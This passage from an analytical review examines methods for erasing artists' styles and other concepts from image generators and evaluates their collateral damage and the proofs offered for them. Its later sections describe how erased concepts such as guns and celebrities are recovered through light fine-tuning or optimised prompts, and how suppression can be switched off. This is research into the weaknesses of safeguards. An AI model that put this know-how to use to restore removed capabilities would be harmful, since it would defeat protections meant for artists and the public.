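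Erasing a style did 34.5% of its damage to near concepts and 32.5% to far ones, while erasing an object did 39.4% to near concepts and 29.4% to far ones. A second way of measuring changes in style gave 34.3% and 33.7% for styles, and 40.7% and 27.4% for objects. The difference between styles and objects was larger among the eight worst-affected concepts, where near ones made up 37.0% for styles and 46.5% for objects by the first measure.

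If the damage were unrelated to similarity, each group would receive 33.3% of it, and the figures for styles are very close to that. A retain set of the most similar artists would therefore cover only about a third of the measured harm. Someone who erases Monet may think of protecting Renoir and Pissarro, but probably not pop art. Protecting similar artists might even add to the harm elsewhere, as in the example with p and q.

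However, these figures are shares of the damage and don't measure its total. Any edit changes pictures slightly, and small random changes would also be spread evenly, so an even split could mean widespread harm or very little. EraseBench shows that the harm to similar artists can be large. The two results are compatible if erasing a style does a good deal of damage to everything. They do not show whether the damage is unavoidable, which depends partly on how much concepts overlap inside the model.

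### Suppressing a style only on request

Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is better to leave the weights alone and suppress a style only while the model is answering a request for it. They call this style purification, and their method CAPE. For a request such as a village in the style of Van Gogh, CAPE compares three prompts:

- the anchor, which is the village by Van Gogh
- the positive, which is a different scene by Van Gogh
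- the negative, which is the same village by another artist

The anchor shares its style with the positive and its content with the negative. CAPE collects the model's activations for all three, A, P and N, and looks for directions u that maximise

J(u) = uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

Here Σ_AP is the covariance between the activations for the anchor and the positive, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The top of the fraction rewards a direction for what the two Van Goghs have in common. The bottom penalises it for what the two villages have in common, and also corrects for how much the anchor's activations vary along that direction in any case. The weight λ, which is 0.2, sets the size of the penalty for content. The best directions are the solutions of a generalised eigenvalue problem,

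(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u = ρ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

apart from a small term that keeps the calculation stable. Each solution comes with a score, ρ. CAPE keeps the 15 directions with the highest scores, because a style involves colour, texture and brushwork and is unlikely to lie along a single direction.

CAPE then intervenes in the self-attention layers, where each patch of a picture draws on other patches. A patch's query helps determine which patches it draws on, and its key and value control what other patches take from it. CAPE leaves the queries alone because they matter more for layout. It takes the component of each key and value along the 15 directions and subtracts 0.6 to 1.8 times that component. The factor is larger for patches that show more of the style, so Van Gogh's swirling sky changes more than an ordinary object below it. A factor above 1 reverses the component, much as ESD's training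 target does.

Zhang and colleagues compared CAPE with seven other methods on seven artists. The table shows three of them, and higher is better throughout.

| Measure | CAPE | ESD-x | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in texture and colour statistics | 0.149 | 0.097 | 0.108 |
| Visual distance from other pictures in the style | 0.152 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| Change according to a model trained to compare styles | 0.248 | 0.366 | 0.274 |
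| Fall in CLIP's match to the artist | 3.01 | 4.30 | 4.88 |
| Requested objects still recognisable | 97.5% | 93.4% | 97.3% |

CAPE scores best on the first two measures and the last, where it barely beats MACE. It does worse on the other two, which come closest to measuring whose style a picture is in. Zhang and colleagues reply that large changes to the whole picture can inflate both scores. They may be right, but an artist who objects to imitations would want the pictures to stop being recognizable as their style, and ESD-x and MACE did more to achieve that. The test was small, with three prompts per artist and five pictures per prompt.

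More worryingly, the 15 directions were supposed to pick out style but tracked content just as well. On prompts that CAPE had not seen, they scored 10.157 for responding to shared style and 10.170 for responding to shared content. Zhang and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that style and content share a good deal of structure in the model. An apple by Van Gogh, for example, differs from one by Monet in its outline as well as its paint. When Zhang and colleagues used random directions instead, CLIP's match to the artist still fell by 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the chosen ones. Much of the effect evidently comes from disturbing the keys and values, whichever directions are used.

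They also acknowledge that CAPE suits styles that consist mainly of brushwork, texture and colour, and may do worse with those that depend on distorted figures or composition. El Greco's elongated saints would presumably be difficult. In their examples, CAPE still worked when the prompt misspelt Van Gogh's name or only described his brushwork, but a service would need a way to recognise such requests. Since CAPE does not change the weights, the model keeps every ingredient, and anyone who can switch CAPE off can still generate the style.

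### Looking for the features that make up a style

In principle, sparse autoencoders offer a more selective approach because researchers could switch off a style's features and leave the rest. Lei and Yao (2026) tried this in *SharedSAE*, using one dictionary of 10,240 features for four parts of SDXL, a newer image generator, and for all 50 steps of making a picture. They found a concept's features by comparing prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned the concept, then suppressed the ten most distinctive features in each part.

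This removed most of the objects they tried, but five styles (Monet, Van Gogh, ukiyo-e, watercolour and cyberpunk) were much harder to remove. Suppressing 50 features instead of 10 weakened the styles but did not fully remove them or consistently produce a neutral photographic look. Lei and Yao attribute this to the way a style is spread across an image. Cyberpunk, for example, consists of neon colours, reflections and strong lighting across the signs, the road and the distant buildings.

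Their procedure also excludes any feature that is active more than 90% of the time, so that generic features do not dominate the selection. This is a sensible way to protect ingredients, since most pictures probably need a feature that is nearly always active. But Lei and Yao report that the filter can easily exclude features of a style as well. There appears to be the same trade-off as with the edits to the weights, because sparing the common features can leave some of the style in place, while including them in the selection risks harming other pictures.

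Lei and Yao nevertheless infer that styles can be erased and that the main difficulty is finding the right features. When they suppressed the features on the same prompts they had used to find them, all five styles weakened, and cyberpunk and Monet became neutral. But the features may have been partly specific to those pictures. It is hard to tell, because the evidence on styles consists of example images without scores.

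In another of their examples, an ingredient remained after the concept was erased. When they erased a green truck, the truck disappeared but the green stayed and leaked into the background where the truck had been.

### The Van Gogh test

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent comparison in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. They used each of seven methods to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then requested pictures in the styles of five other artists (Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol) and pictures of five everyday objects. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a detector failed to find the requested style or object. A high figure is good in the first column and bad in the other two.

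| Method | Van Gogh | Other artists | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| UCE | 43.5 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5 | 39.2 | 0.9 |
| ESD | 90.0 | 37.0 | 0.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0 | 27.2 | 0.7 |
| SLD-max | 97.0 | 40.2 | 1.7 |
| SAeUron | 100.0 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| CeFlune | 100.0 | 22.8 | 3.0 |

SAeUron, which also uses a sparse autoencoder, has a perfect score for removing Van Gogh, but it also removed every apple, cup, sofa, bicycle and dog. A model that produced only blank images would get the same score for removing Van Gogh, so the score doesn't show that SAeUron can remove a style selectively. It did similar damage when Li and colleagues used it to erase nudity and four kinds of object, so the problem may lie in how they applied it rather than in styles themselves. The other artists' styles seem to have survived better than the objects, probably because the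 detector was lenient and counted an artist as present if the name was among its ten best guesses.

Li and colleagues' own method, CeFlune, compares how parts of the network respond to the concept's name and to an empty prompt, then retrains only the parts whose responses differ most clearly. It removed Van Gogh's style completely. Afterwards, the detector missed the other artists' styles in 22.8% of pictures and the objects in 3.0%. The detector had missed those styles in 6.2% of pictures before any erasure, so CeFlune added about 17 percentage points.

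CeFlune kept the other artists' styles detectable more often than ESD or AdvUnlearn did, which is a good result, but the detector does not measure all of the damage. CLIP's score for how well the other artists' pictures matched their prompts fell from 31.5 to 24.9 with CeFlune, compared with 29.1 for ESD and 29.9 for AdvUnlearn. For objects, it fell from 30.4 to 27.4 with CeFlune, again further than with either of the other methods.

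Every method except SAeUron left the objects almost unaffected but noticeably damaged the other artists' styles. Zhang and colleagues found the damage evenly spread. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues check only whether a dog is still recognisable, whereas Zhang and colleagues count any change in how it looks. A model can easily lose some of its ways of painting a dog and still produce a recognisable one, and those ways of painting are the ingredients that matter here.

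Li and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model with a different design. Before any editing, the detector already missed Van Gogh in 32.5% of its pictures. UCE raised this only to 38.5%. ESD raised it to 100%, but the score for matching ordinary captions fell from 25.4 to 14.5. CeFlune raised it to 99.0%, with a caption score of 24.8. Li and colleagues had to adapt UCE and ESD to the new design themselves, and a better adaptation might do less harm. Even so, success on a 2022 model is weak evidence that a method will work on a current one.

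## Whether overlap between concepts sets a minimum of damage

When researchers erased an artist's style from an image generator, the methods that removed it most thoroughly also did the most damage to similar artists' styles. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) argues that no method can fully avoid such damage when concepts overlap inside the model. Its large experiment on objects such as horses and castles gives this claim some support, but its proof has serious gaps.

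### Measuring the overlap

Wang and colleagues record the activations of one cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4, halfway through making a picture, and average them over the picture. Each prompt then corresponds to a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept's activation region is the set of points for all prompts whose pictures contain the concept, and each region is widened by a radius ρ so that nearby points count as inside it. The entanglement coefficient, κ, is the share of the target's widened region that other concepts' widened regions also occupy:

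κ = volume(target's region ∩ other concepts' regions) / volume(target's region)

If κ is 0, the target has its region to itself, and if κ is 1, it shares all of it.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so the researchers estimate κ from samples. For "horse", they ran 50 prompts about horses and the same 50 about each of seven neighbouring concepts, such as mare, pony and donkey. For 81% of the horse points, a neighbour's point was at least as close as two horse points typically are to each other, so κ is 0.81. Mare alone covers 78% of the horse points. "Castle" has a κ of 0.27, and each of its six neighbours, which include fortress and palace, covers only 5 to 12% of its points.

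### From overlap to a minimum

The theorem relates two quantities. An erasure is ε-robust if no prompt of any kind produces the target with a probability above ε. It achieves γ-preservation if it moves the activations for other concepts' prompts by less than γ on average. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Assume that the probability of drawing a horse changes by at most L for each unit that the activations move.
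2. Before the edit, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse with probability 1. Afterwards, the probability can be at most ε. The edit must therefore move that prompt's activations by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. Assume that the edit moves every prompt in the widened horse region at least that far, including any prompts for donkeys.
4. Assume that at least a fraction κ of the prompts for other concepts fall in that region.
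5. The average movement for other concepts is then at least κ times (1 − ε)/L, so

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

If this is right, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible whenever κ is above zero.

### Thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues applied thirteen erasure methods to five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. They requested pictures of each target by name and through scenes that suggest it, such as a jockey at a racetrack for horse, as well as pictures of neighbouring concepts and some unrelated objects. CLIP assigned each picture one of 65 labels. The erasure score is the percentage of pictures requested by name that CLIP did not label as the target. The preservation score is how often CLIP labelled neighbouring concepts correctly, as a percentage of the rate before the edit.

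No method averaged both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for preservation. TRUST, which retrains only the neurons most closely associated with the target, came close, with 94.2 for erasure and 76.4 for preservation. UCE had the best preservation score, 88.6, but scored only 80.6 for erasure. STEREO searches for encodings that bring the target back and suppresses those too. It erased almost everything, but its preservation score was 18.0.

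Despite these averages, a few methods passed both thresholds on individual targets. On castle, AdvUnlearn scored 100 and 83.1, and SEOT, which alters the encoded prompt, scored 98.0 and 98.2. On snake, one of five further targets tested with four methods, ESD scored 97.9 and 81.3. Castle and snake have the lowest κ of the ten targets. The other eight have a κ of 0.52 or more, and no method passed both thresholds on any of them in the results reported for individual targets.

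STEREO's preservation score falls as κ rises, from 31.96 for castle to 1.81 for dog. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between its score and κ is about −0.8. This strong relationship may partly reflect the choice of neighbours. All five of dog's neighbours (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are dogs, so robustly erasing dogs must erase them too, regardless of the geometry. Four of horse's seven neighbours are horses, but only one of cat's five, the kitten, is a cat in the everyday sense. Castle's neighbours include palaces and cathedrals, which are not castles. The share of neighbours that are examples of the target therefore rises in much the same order as κ.

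Nearly all the neighbours of the five further targets are examples of the target, as cobras are snakes and oaks are trees. κ ranges from 0.37 to 0.83 across these targets, but preservation averaged over the four methods falls only from 65.0 to 58.8. Overlap may well matter, but probably less than the difference between castle and dog suggests.

### The horse calculation

The theorem is about movement, so Wang and colleagues also measured how far the neighbours' activations moved. When STEREO erased horse, they moved by 233.4 on average. Indirect prompts still produced the target about 3.5% of the time across the five targets, so ε is about 0.035. If STEREO did only the minimum damage, then

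L = 0.81 × (1 − 0.035) / 233.4 ≈ 0.0033

or about 0.0035 if the erasure were perfect. The other targets give similar values, which the researchers take as a sign that STEREO operates at the minimum. But they infer L from the same movements that the formula is meant to predict, so the test can't check how large the minimum is. It can only check whether movement is proportional to κ. The four animals have similar κ and similar movements, so the result depends on castle, the only target of the five with a low κ.

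It also depends on combining κ from the middle of the network with the movements from a later layer. The researchers also report κ at the later layer, and the table shows L recalculated from their rounded figures for both layers.

| Target | κ, middle layer | κ, later layer | Movement, later layer | L using middle κ | L using later κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0.39 | 75.9 | 0.0034 | 0.0050 |
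| Cat | 0.77 | 0.36 | 234.2 | 0.0032 | 0.0015 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 0.61 | 233.4 | 0.0033 | 0.0025 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 0.91 | 240.9 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 0.76 | 257.0 | 0.0033 | 0.0029 |

The theorem requires κ and the movement to come from the same layer, and when they do, L varies more than threefold. At that layer, castle overlaps with its neighbours slightly more than cat does with its own, yet STEREO moved cat's neighbours three times as far as castle's. The researchers reply that they rely only on the ranking of κ, which is fairly stable across layers. A ranking can show that one target is harder to erase than another, but it isn't enough to calculate the minimum damage.

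AdvUnlearn's results also suggest that STEREO does much more damage than any minimum would require. AdvUnlearn erased cat more completely than STEREO did, and CLIP detected no cats after either direct or indirect prompts. Yet it moved the neighbours by only 110.5, less than half as far as STEREO did. L might differ between the two edited models, but then the value inferred from STEREO would be of little use for estimating how much damage a better method would have to do.

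### Gaps in the proof

Step 4 wrongly uses κ, the share of the horse region that other concepts cover, as the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in that region. The researchers' vocabulary has 64 concepts besides horse, and only seven of them overlap with it noticeably. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the horse region, that would be 7/64 of the prompts, or 11%, not 81%. Averaging over the seven neighbours alone would raise the share, but κ still wouldn't measure it, because mares could cover most of the horse region while many prompts for mares fell outside it. Wang and colleagues state the assumption behind step 4 in their appendix and say that it holds if activations are spread roughly evenly within each region, but that isn't enough, because the regions also differ in size and number.

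Step 3 assumes that an edit treats two prompts alike if their activations at one layer are similar. The justification is continuity, meaning that small differences in activations should lead to small differences in movement. But the prompts "horse" and "donkey" have different text encodings, and an edit can use that difference even if their activations at the chosen layer are nearly the same.

Continuity would not be enough even if the layer showed everything. By step 1, a prompt that always produces a horse and one that never does must be at least 1/L apart. Suppose the horse prompt is at 0 on a line, the donkey prompt is at 1/L, and the probability of a horse falls evenly from 1 to 0 between them. An edit can move the horse prompt to (1 − ε)/L and leave the donkey prompt where it is, with the movement shrinking gradually in between. The probability of a horse then falls to ε, as required,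 and the model in effect draws something very like a donkey when asked for a horse. If the radius ρ is also 1/L, half of the horse's region overlaps with the donkey's, so κ is 0.5 and the formula requires an average movement of at least (1 − ε)/2L for donkey prompts, but the actual movement is zero.

Some change is still unavoidable, and showing this requires no theorem about regions. Most pictures of jockeys contain a horse, so an edit that removes horses must change those pictures.

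Finally, Step 1 limits how much a picture can change when the activations move by a given amount, but it does not imply that the picture must change at all, so movement does not necessarily mean damage. When the target was dog, ESD moved the neighbours' activations by 235.4 and had a preservation score of 93.5, while STEREO moved them by 257.0 and had a score of 1.8. ESD erased dogs less thoroughly, but the example shows that similar amounts of movement can cause very different amounts of damage.

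### Better evidence that overlap matters

The conclusion could still be true even though the proof is flawed. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a more controlled test on language models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles, but for part of the training, they let biology articles change only a small reserved portion of each layer. The longer they did this, the further apart the model's activations for biology and other subjects became. They then used three standard methods to make each model unlearn biology.

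At the same level of forgetting, under two of the methods, the models with the most separate biology lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the most entangled model did. Under the third, they lost about three-quarters as much. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) had already reported that unlearning was harder when the material to forget and the material to keep were more entangled, but it varied the material. Wybitul and colleagues kept the material and the methods the same, so their results are good evidence that how a model is organised matters. They acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the overlap. It also concentrated biology in certain weights, which could itself make biology easier to remove. They did not test whether damage is proportional to overlap.

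### Edits that depend on the request

An edit that depends on the prompt can use the gap in step 3. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) scales its edit by how closely the prompt's encoding matches the target, so unrelated prompts leave the activations unchanged. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) uses a similar gate and also reduces the parts of the edit that the target shares with concepts to be kept.

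When Upman and colleagues used their method to erase Monet, CLIP's measure of the match to his style fell from 29.0 to 24.6. For four other artists, FID, which measures the difference between two sets of pictures, was only 4 to 7, compared with 26 to 208 for five older methods. AdaVD, which has the same gate but makes no allowance for shared parts, scored 6.5 to 8.5, so the gate seems to account for most of the improvement over the older methods.

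*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves shared parts out of the edit. After it erased Rembrandt's style, CLIP recognised that style in 2.9% of pictures requested by his name, and still recognised Van Gogh, Picasso and Hokusai in at least 96.7% of theirs. Yet Van Gogh's and Picasso's pictures had changed a good deal, with FIDs of 184 and 117. Van Gogh's style was harder to erase, and CLIP still recognised it in 32.9% of pictures after its own erasure.

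These results are encouraging but do not refute the claim about robust erasure. The four artists in Wu and colleagues' test are very different, and neither test of styles reports results for indirect prompts. A robust gate must detect a description of Monet's style that leaves out his name, and must not fire on a request for hazy light in another artist's style. Wu and colleagues found that an older method's gate, set to erase the cartoon character Sonic, wrongly fired on 65% of the activations for Snoopy and missed 21% of those for Sonic. Upman and colleagues found that protecting concepts too similar to the target weakened the erasure. Overlap can therefore still cause damage if it makes requests hard to tell apart. Like other ways of suppressing a style at generation time, these edits also leave the ability in the weights.

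### What the bound would predict for a style

Wang and colleagues suggest that Monet would have a high κ because he is surrounded by other Impressionists, but they did not measure any styles. They also could not measure κ on the newer generator FLUX, where a substitute measure came out near 1 even for an aeroplane and a teapot. ESD still harmed neighbouring concepts on FLUX. After it erased "dog", preservation was 35.6 for neighbours and 96.9 for unrelated objects. On SDXL, where they could measure κ, the value for "castle" was 0.72 instead of 0.27, so overlap depends on the model as well as the concept.

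If the formula held and both styles were erased equally thoroughly, the minimum damage for a style with a κ of 0.8 would be four times that for a style with a κ of 0.2. This minimum would apply to the average movement over everything else, not to each ingredient. In linear erasure, a style made of many weak ingredients can be removed with very little damage to any one of them. Such a style could still share nearly all of its region with other styles, so a high κ need not mean serious harm to its ingredients.

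The existing way of estimating κ would probably give almost every style a high value. It counts a neighbour as overlapping if the neighbour is as close to the target as two of the target's own points typically are to each other. Monet's harbours, gardens and cathedrals would be far apart, so a harbour by almost anyone might count as overlapping with his style. Comparing pictures of the same subject by different artists would reduce this problem. The estimate would then have to be low for clearly unrelated styles, a check that the measure on FLUX failed.

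A proper test would use styles with a wide range of κ and include their ingredients among the concepts to be kept, such as hazy light or visible brushwork requested without an artist's name. The concepts to be kept should also include distant styles, since Zhang and colleagues found that erasing a style harmed near and far concepts almost equally. Researchers would measure κ and movement at the same layer, estimate L from separate prompts, and directly count how many other prompts fall in the style's region. They would then erase each style equally thoroughly with several methods, including one whose effect depends on the request, and check whether the model could still produce the ingredients. Harm that grew with κ under every method would be good evidence for a minimum amount of damage, though a better method might still be found. A single method that erased a high-κ style, even under indirect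 prompts, and left the ingredients usable would show that high overlap does not make serious damage unavoidable.

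## Rebuilding a removed style from what is left

If an edit removed an artist's style from a model but left every ingredient usable, the model would lack only the recipe, which is the information about what to combine and in what proportions. According to the recipe argument, if this information is short, someone can supply it again. The better an edit preserves the ingredients, the less information someone has to supply to restore the style.

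By a rough calculation, a recipe for a style could be as short as a short sentence. Suppose the rates of 150 common words stand in for an author's style, and each rate is recorded as one of eight levels, from far below average to far above it. Each level takes three bits, so the whole profile takes 450 bits, or about 56 bytes. Like the forgotten melody, the profile is one of too many possibilities (2⁴⁵⁰) to find by guessing, but anyone with a few of the author's books could measure it and put it back.

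A real style involves far more than word rates, but a recipe for one can be a set of examples from which the model infers the rest, instead of a list of features. The strength of the argument then depends on how many examples the model needs and whether its remaining ingredients are enough to rebuild the style.

### A model that had hardly seen any art

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model almost entirely without art, instead of erasing painters from an existing one. They started with a large collection of captioned photographs and discarded any whose caption contained a word such as "painting" or "mosaic", then any that CLIP scored as too close to such words. This left 9.11 million images. They estimate that more than 191 million of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, about a third, contain artwork. They also chose a text encoder trained only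 on text, which may have learned facts about Van Gogh but not what his pictures look like.

They then taught the model one artist at a time, using 17 artists and between 9 and 50 paintings by each, about 22 on average. The original weights stayed fixed, and the training adjusted only a small adapter. Each painting had a caption describing its content, C, and a second version, C*, which added "in the style of V* art", where V* is a made-up word. The adapter learned to minimise

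‖ε′(x, C*) − ε‖² + w‖ε′(x, C) − ε₀(x, C)‖²

where x is a noisy version of the painting, ε is the noise in it, ε′ is the adapted model's prediction of that noise and ε₀ is the original model's. The first term teaches the style. The second penalises any change when the made-up word is absent, so that the style stays separate from the content. When the researchers restyled existing pictures, this second term raised the style score from 0.14 to 0.29.

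The table shows how closely new pictures matched the artists' paintings, as measured by a model trained to compare styles, and how often viewers preferred the adapted photograph model to the alternative. The StyleAligned method copies the style of a single reference picture without any training.

| Model and method | Style similarity | Viewers who preferred the adapted photograph model |
|---|---|---|
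| Photograph model with adapter | 0.34 | – |
| Stable Diffusion, given the artist's name | 0.22 | 76.2% |
| Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned | 0.47 | 31.5% |

The adapted model did slightly worse than name prompting at preserving the requested content, with a score of 0.21 against 0.26.

The comparison with name prompting favours the adapter. The researchers picked paintings that were consistent in colour and brushwork, trained the adapter on them, then scored the results against the same set. Stable Diffusion had only the artist's name, which covers a whole career. When the researchers made the comparison fairer by giving Stable Diffusion the same kind of adapter, viewers liked the two models' pictures about equally. Once a model had a couple of dozen paintings to learn from, earlier training on millions of artworks made little difference to how much viewers liked its pictures.

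Ren and colleagues also trained an adapter on 11 works by the artist Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. Kenny found the compositions weak but said "I see me in them, yes, very strongly", and thought people who knew his work would see him in them too. This is only one artist's opinion, but it is close to the test that matters to Rutkowski.

### Where the ingredients came from

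If the recipe argument explains these results, the photographs supplied the ingredients and the paintings supplied the recipe. Ren and colleagues looked for evidence by estimating which training images had most influenced particular pictures. The five most influential images for a Picasso-like picture were all paintings, but the most influential ones for a Matisse-like picture and a Lichtenstein-like picture were photographs. The researchers suggest that photographs of the natural world may already contain the foundations of visual style.

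The evidence for that suggestion is weak. It rests on a small number of examples, and the researchers acknowledge that their attribution method is an approximation. The evidence also doesn't separate style from content. To make a Matisse-like picture of a park, a model needs a source for the park as well as for the style, and there were about 400,000 photographs for every painting in an artist's set.

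The paintings may instead have supplied the ingredients. Thick brushstrokes and black comic-book outlines are rare in photographs, whereas 20 paintings can contain thousands of brushstrokes. The adapter's small size is some evidence against this. The smallest version changes each weight matrix by the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that is 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. On the restyling task, this version scored 0.29 for style, while one with 64 times as many numbers scored only 0.21. A change this small has to rely largely on what the layers can already do. But it applies to many layers at once, and the combined changes may be enough to add some new brushwork.

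Another possibility is that the model had seen some art in training. When one of the researchers checked 10,000 of the filtered photographs by hand, 71 still contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installation art. At that rate, the full set would contain about 65,000 such photographs. None of the 71 was a painting, but if the full set contained 2,700 paintings, a sample of 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of including none, and 2,700 is far more than the roughly 370 that all 17 adapters used together.

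However, a further test suggests that any leftover art had taught the model little about painting. The researchers searched for an encoding that, when used in place of a word, would make a model paint like Van Gogh without any change to its weights. The search succeeded with Stable Diffusion and failed with the photograph model. So the photograph model met a fairly demanding version of the "no prompt" standard, but it still learned the style from a small set of paintings. The failed search also limits the recipe argument, because a prompt could not make the model combine whatever ingredients it had learned from photographs into the style. The recipe had to be trained into the weights.

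Prior exposure to art clearly helps in some cases. StyleAligned's style score fell from 0.47 on Stable Diffusion to 0.22 on the photograph model. In a smaller comparison with five artists, StyleID, another method that needs no training, fell from 0.29 to 0.11. The adapter, however, scored higher on the photograph model (0.35) than on Stable Diffusion (0.21). One explanation is that a model that has seen a great deal of art can pick up a style from one picture, while a model that has seen almost none needs more pictures and some training.

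An ordinary image generator that has lost only Van Gogh's style is much more like the first of these, since it still has the styles of Monet, Gauguin and thousands of others. A single Van Gogh painting might be enough to rebuild the style, although Ren and colleagues did not test an edited model.

Their results also give a measure of how hard a style is to relearn. A model that had never had the style learned it from between 9 and 50 paintings with a short period of training. Even a perfect erasure could not be expected to make relearning harder than that without also making the model worse at learning styles in general. Such an erasure would stop people who only type a name, but someone with the weights and a book of reproductions could still train the style back in.

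### How many books it takes to learn an author

The closest equivalent for prose is the contest between AI models and trained writers in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. In the first round, both received the same instructions, with 20 excerpts from an author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage to write. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and paired each with a summary of its content, so that the model learned to turn a summary into the author's prose. They left out the passages that readers would later use for comparison.

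Readers then chose between an AI version and a human one without knowing which was which. The researchers report odds ratios, which imply that readers chose the AI version about this often:

| Readers | Question | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
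| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Twenty excerpts and a description were not enough to produce texts that satisfied the trained writers, but the models' own habits, such as overusing clichés, may have interfered. An AI detector flagged 97% of the texts from the first round and only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Newer models may also do better from a prompt alone, so the result doesn't show that the recipe for a style is too long to fit in a prompt.

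Having more than a couple of books to train on hardly seemed to matter. The researchers could use two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. Across the 30 authors, readers' preference for the AI version was unrelated to the amount of training text. However, the researchers trained for one pass on four of the more prolific authors and for three passes on everyone else, which partly evened out the amount of training.

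Simple statistics suggest why a couple of books might be enough. A writer who uses "upon" three times per thousand words, as Hamilton did, would use it about 195 times in a 65,000-word novel. If the uses are roughly independent, the typical error in estimating the rate from one novel is √195/195, or about 7%. Ten novels would reduce the error to about 2%, but few readers could tell a rate of 3.0 from one of 3.2. Rarer habits take more text to estimate. Two books may not be the minimum, since the researchers always used everything they could get, and Khan and colleagues' imitation system works from only a few hundred words.

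Fine-tuning and then generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The researchers used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service and never had the weights, so keeping the weights private does not by itself stop somebody from training a model to produce a style.

The contest is limited as evidence for the recipe argument in two ways. The human versions were also imitations, so the results show only that readers found the model closer to the author than another imitator was. They don't show that readers would have mistaken the model's writing for the author's. More importantly, fine-tuning may have revived styles that GPT-4o already had, since Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their base models as trained on data including millions of copyrighted works. A proper equivalent of *Opt-In Art* would train a language model on manuals, news and encyclopedias, with no fiction, and then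 fine-tune it on one novelist.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report what appears to be the same contest, so their figures are not independent support. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI writing in 62% afterwards. The paper adds interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned that they had preferred a machine's work to a colleague's. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite similar outside evidence from an article in *The New Yorker*, in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human prose.

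### Erased concepts that come back

Experiments on edited image generators show that erased concepts, including styles, often return after further training. How much this reveals about the erasure depends on the new training data.

In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) erased the styles of Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan from SDXL with a version of ESD. Both styles came back after brief training on pictures in those styles, though the evidence is example images without scores. Their explanation is close to the recipe argument. They say a removed concept is easier to relearn partly because the model has kept related ones, such as skin in the case of nudity. That is plausible, but they did not compare models that had kept the related concepts with models that hadn't.

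*Opt-In Art* suggests that quick relearning of an erased style is weak evidence about whether the erasure worked, because a model that had never had the styles also learned them quickly. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that objects erased with ESD and UCE reappeared in convincing detail after light fine-tuning, and concludes that the model's deeper representations had survived. That conclusion may well be right, but the objects' quick return isn't enough to establish it.

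If a concept returns after unrelated training, that is much better evidence that the model still had what it needed to produce it. Photographs of a dog can't teach a model to draw guns, so if guns come back after training on them, that ability must still have been in the model. *Erased but Recoverable* reports this result. After ESD had erased guns, training on four photographs of a dog raised the success rate of ordinary prompts for guns from 2% to 24%. With one kind of prompt optimised to recover the concept, success rose from 20% to 51%, though with another it fell from 47% to 24%. When UCE had erased guns, success with ordinary prompts rose less, from 8% to 10%.

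*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) found larger effects when the new training used other concepts of the same kind, such as other celebrities after a hundred had been erased. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the erased concept reappeared with four of the paper's seven methods.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
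|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

ESD and EraseDiff evidently only suppressed what they were meant to erase. UCE's results are harder to interpret. UCE changes what a name means to the model, and training on other celebrities does little to reverse that change. The name can stay disconnected from the face even if the rest of the network can still draw it. *Erased or Dormant?* found that objects erased with UCE came back, which is consistent with this.

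Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a simplified linear model and conclude that an erased concept inevitably returns to some degree whenever the new training overlaps with it at all. Their formula for the guaranteed minimum return uses the smallest overlap in any direction of the new training. If even one direction has no overlap with the concept, that minimum is zero, so the formula does not establish their conclusion.

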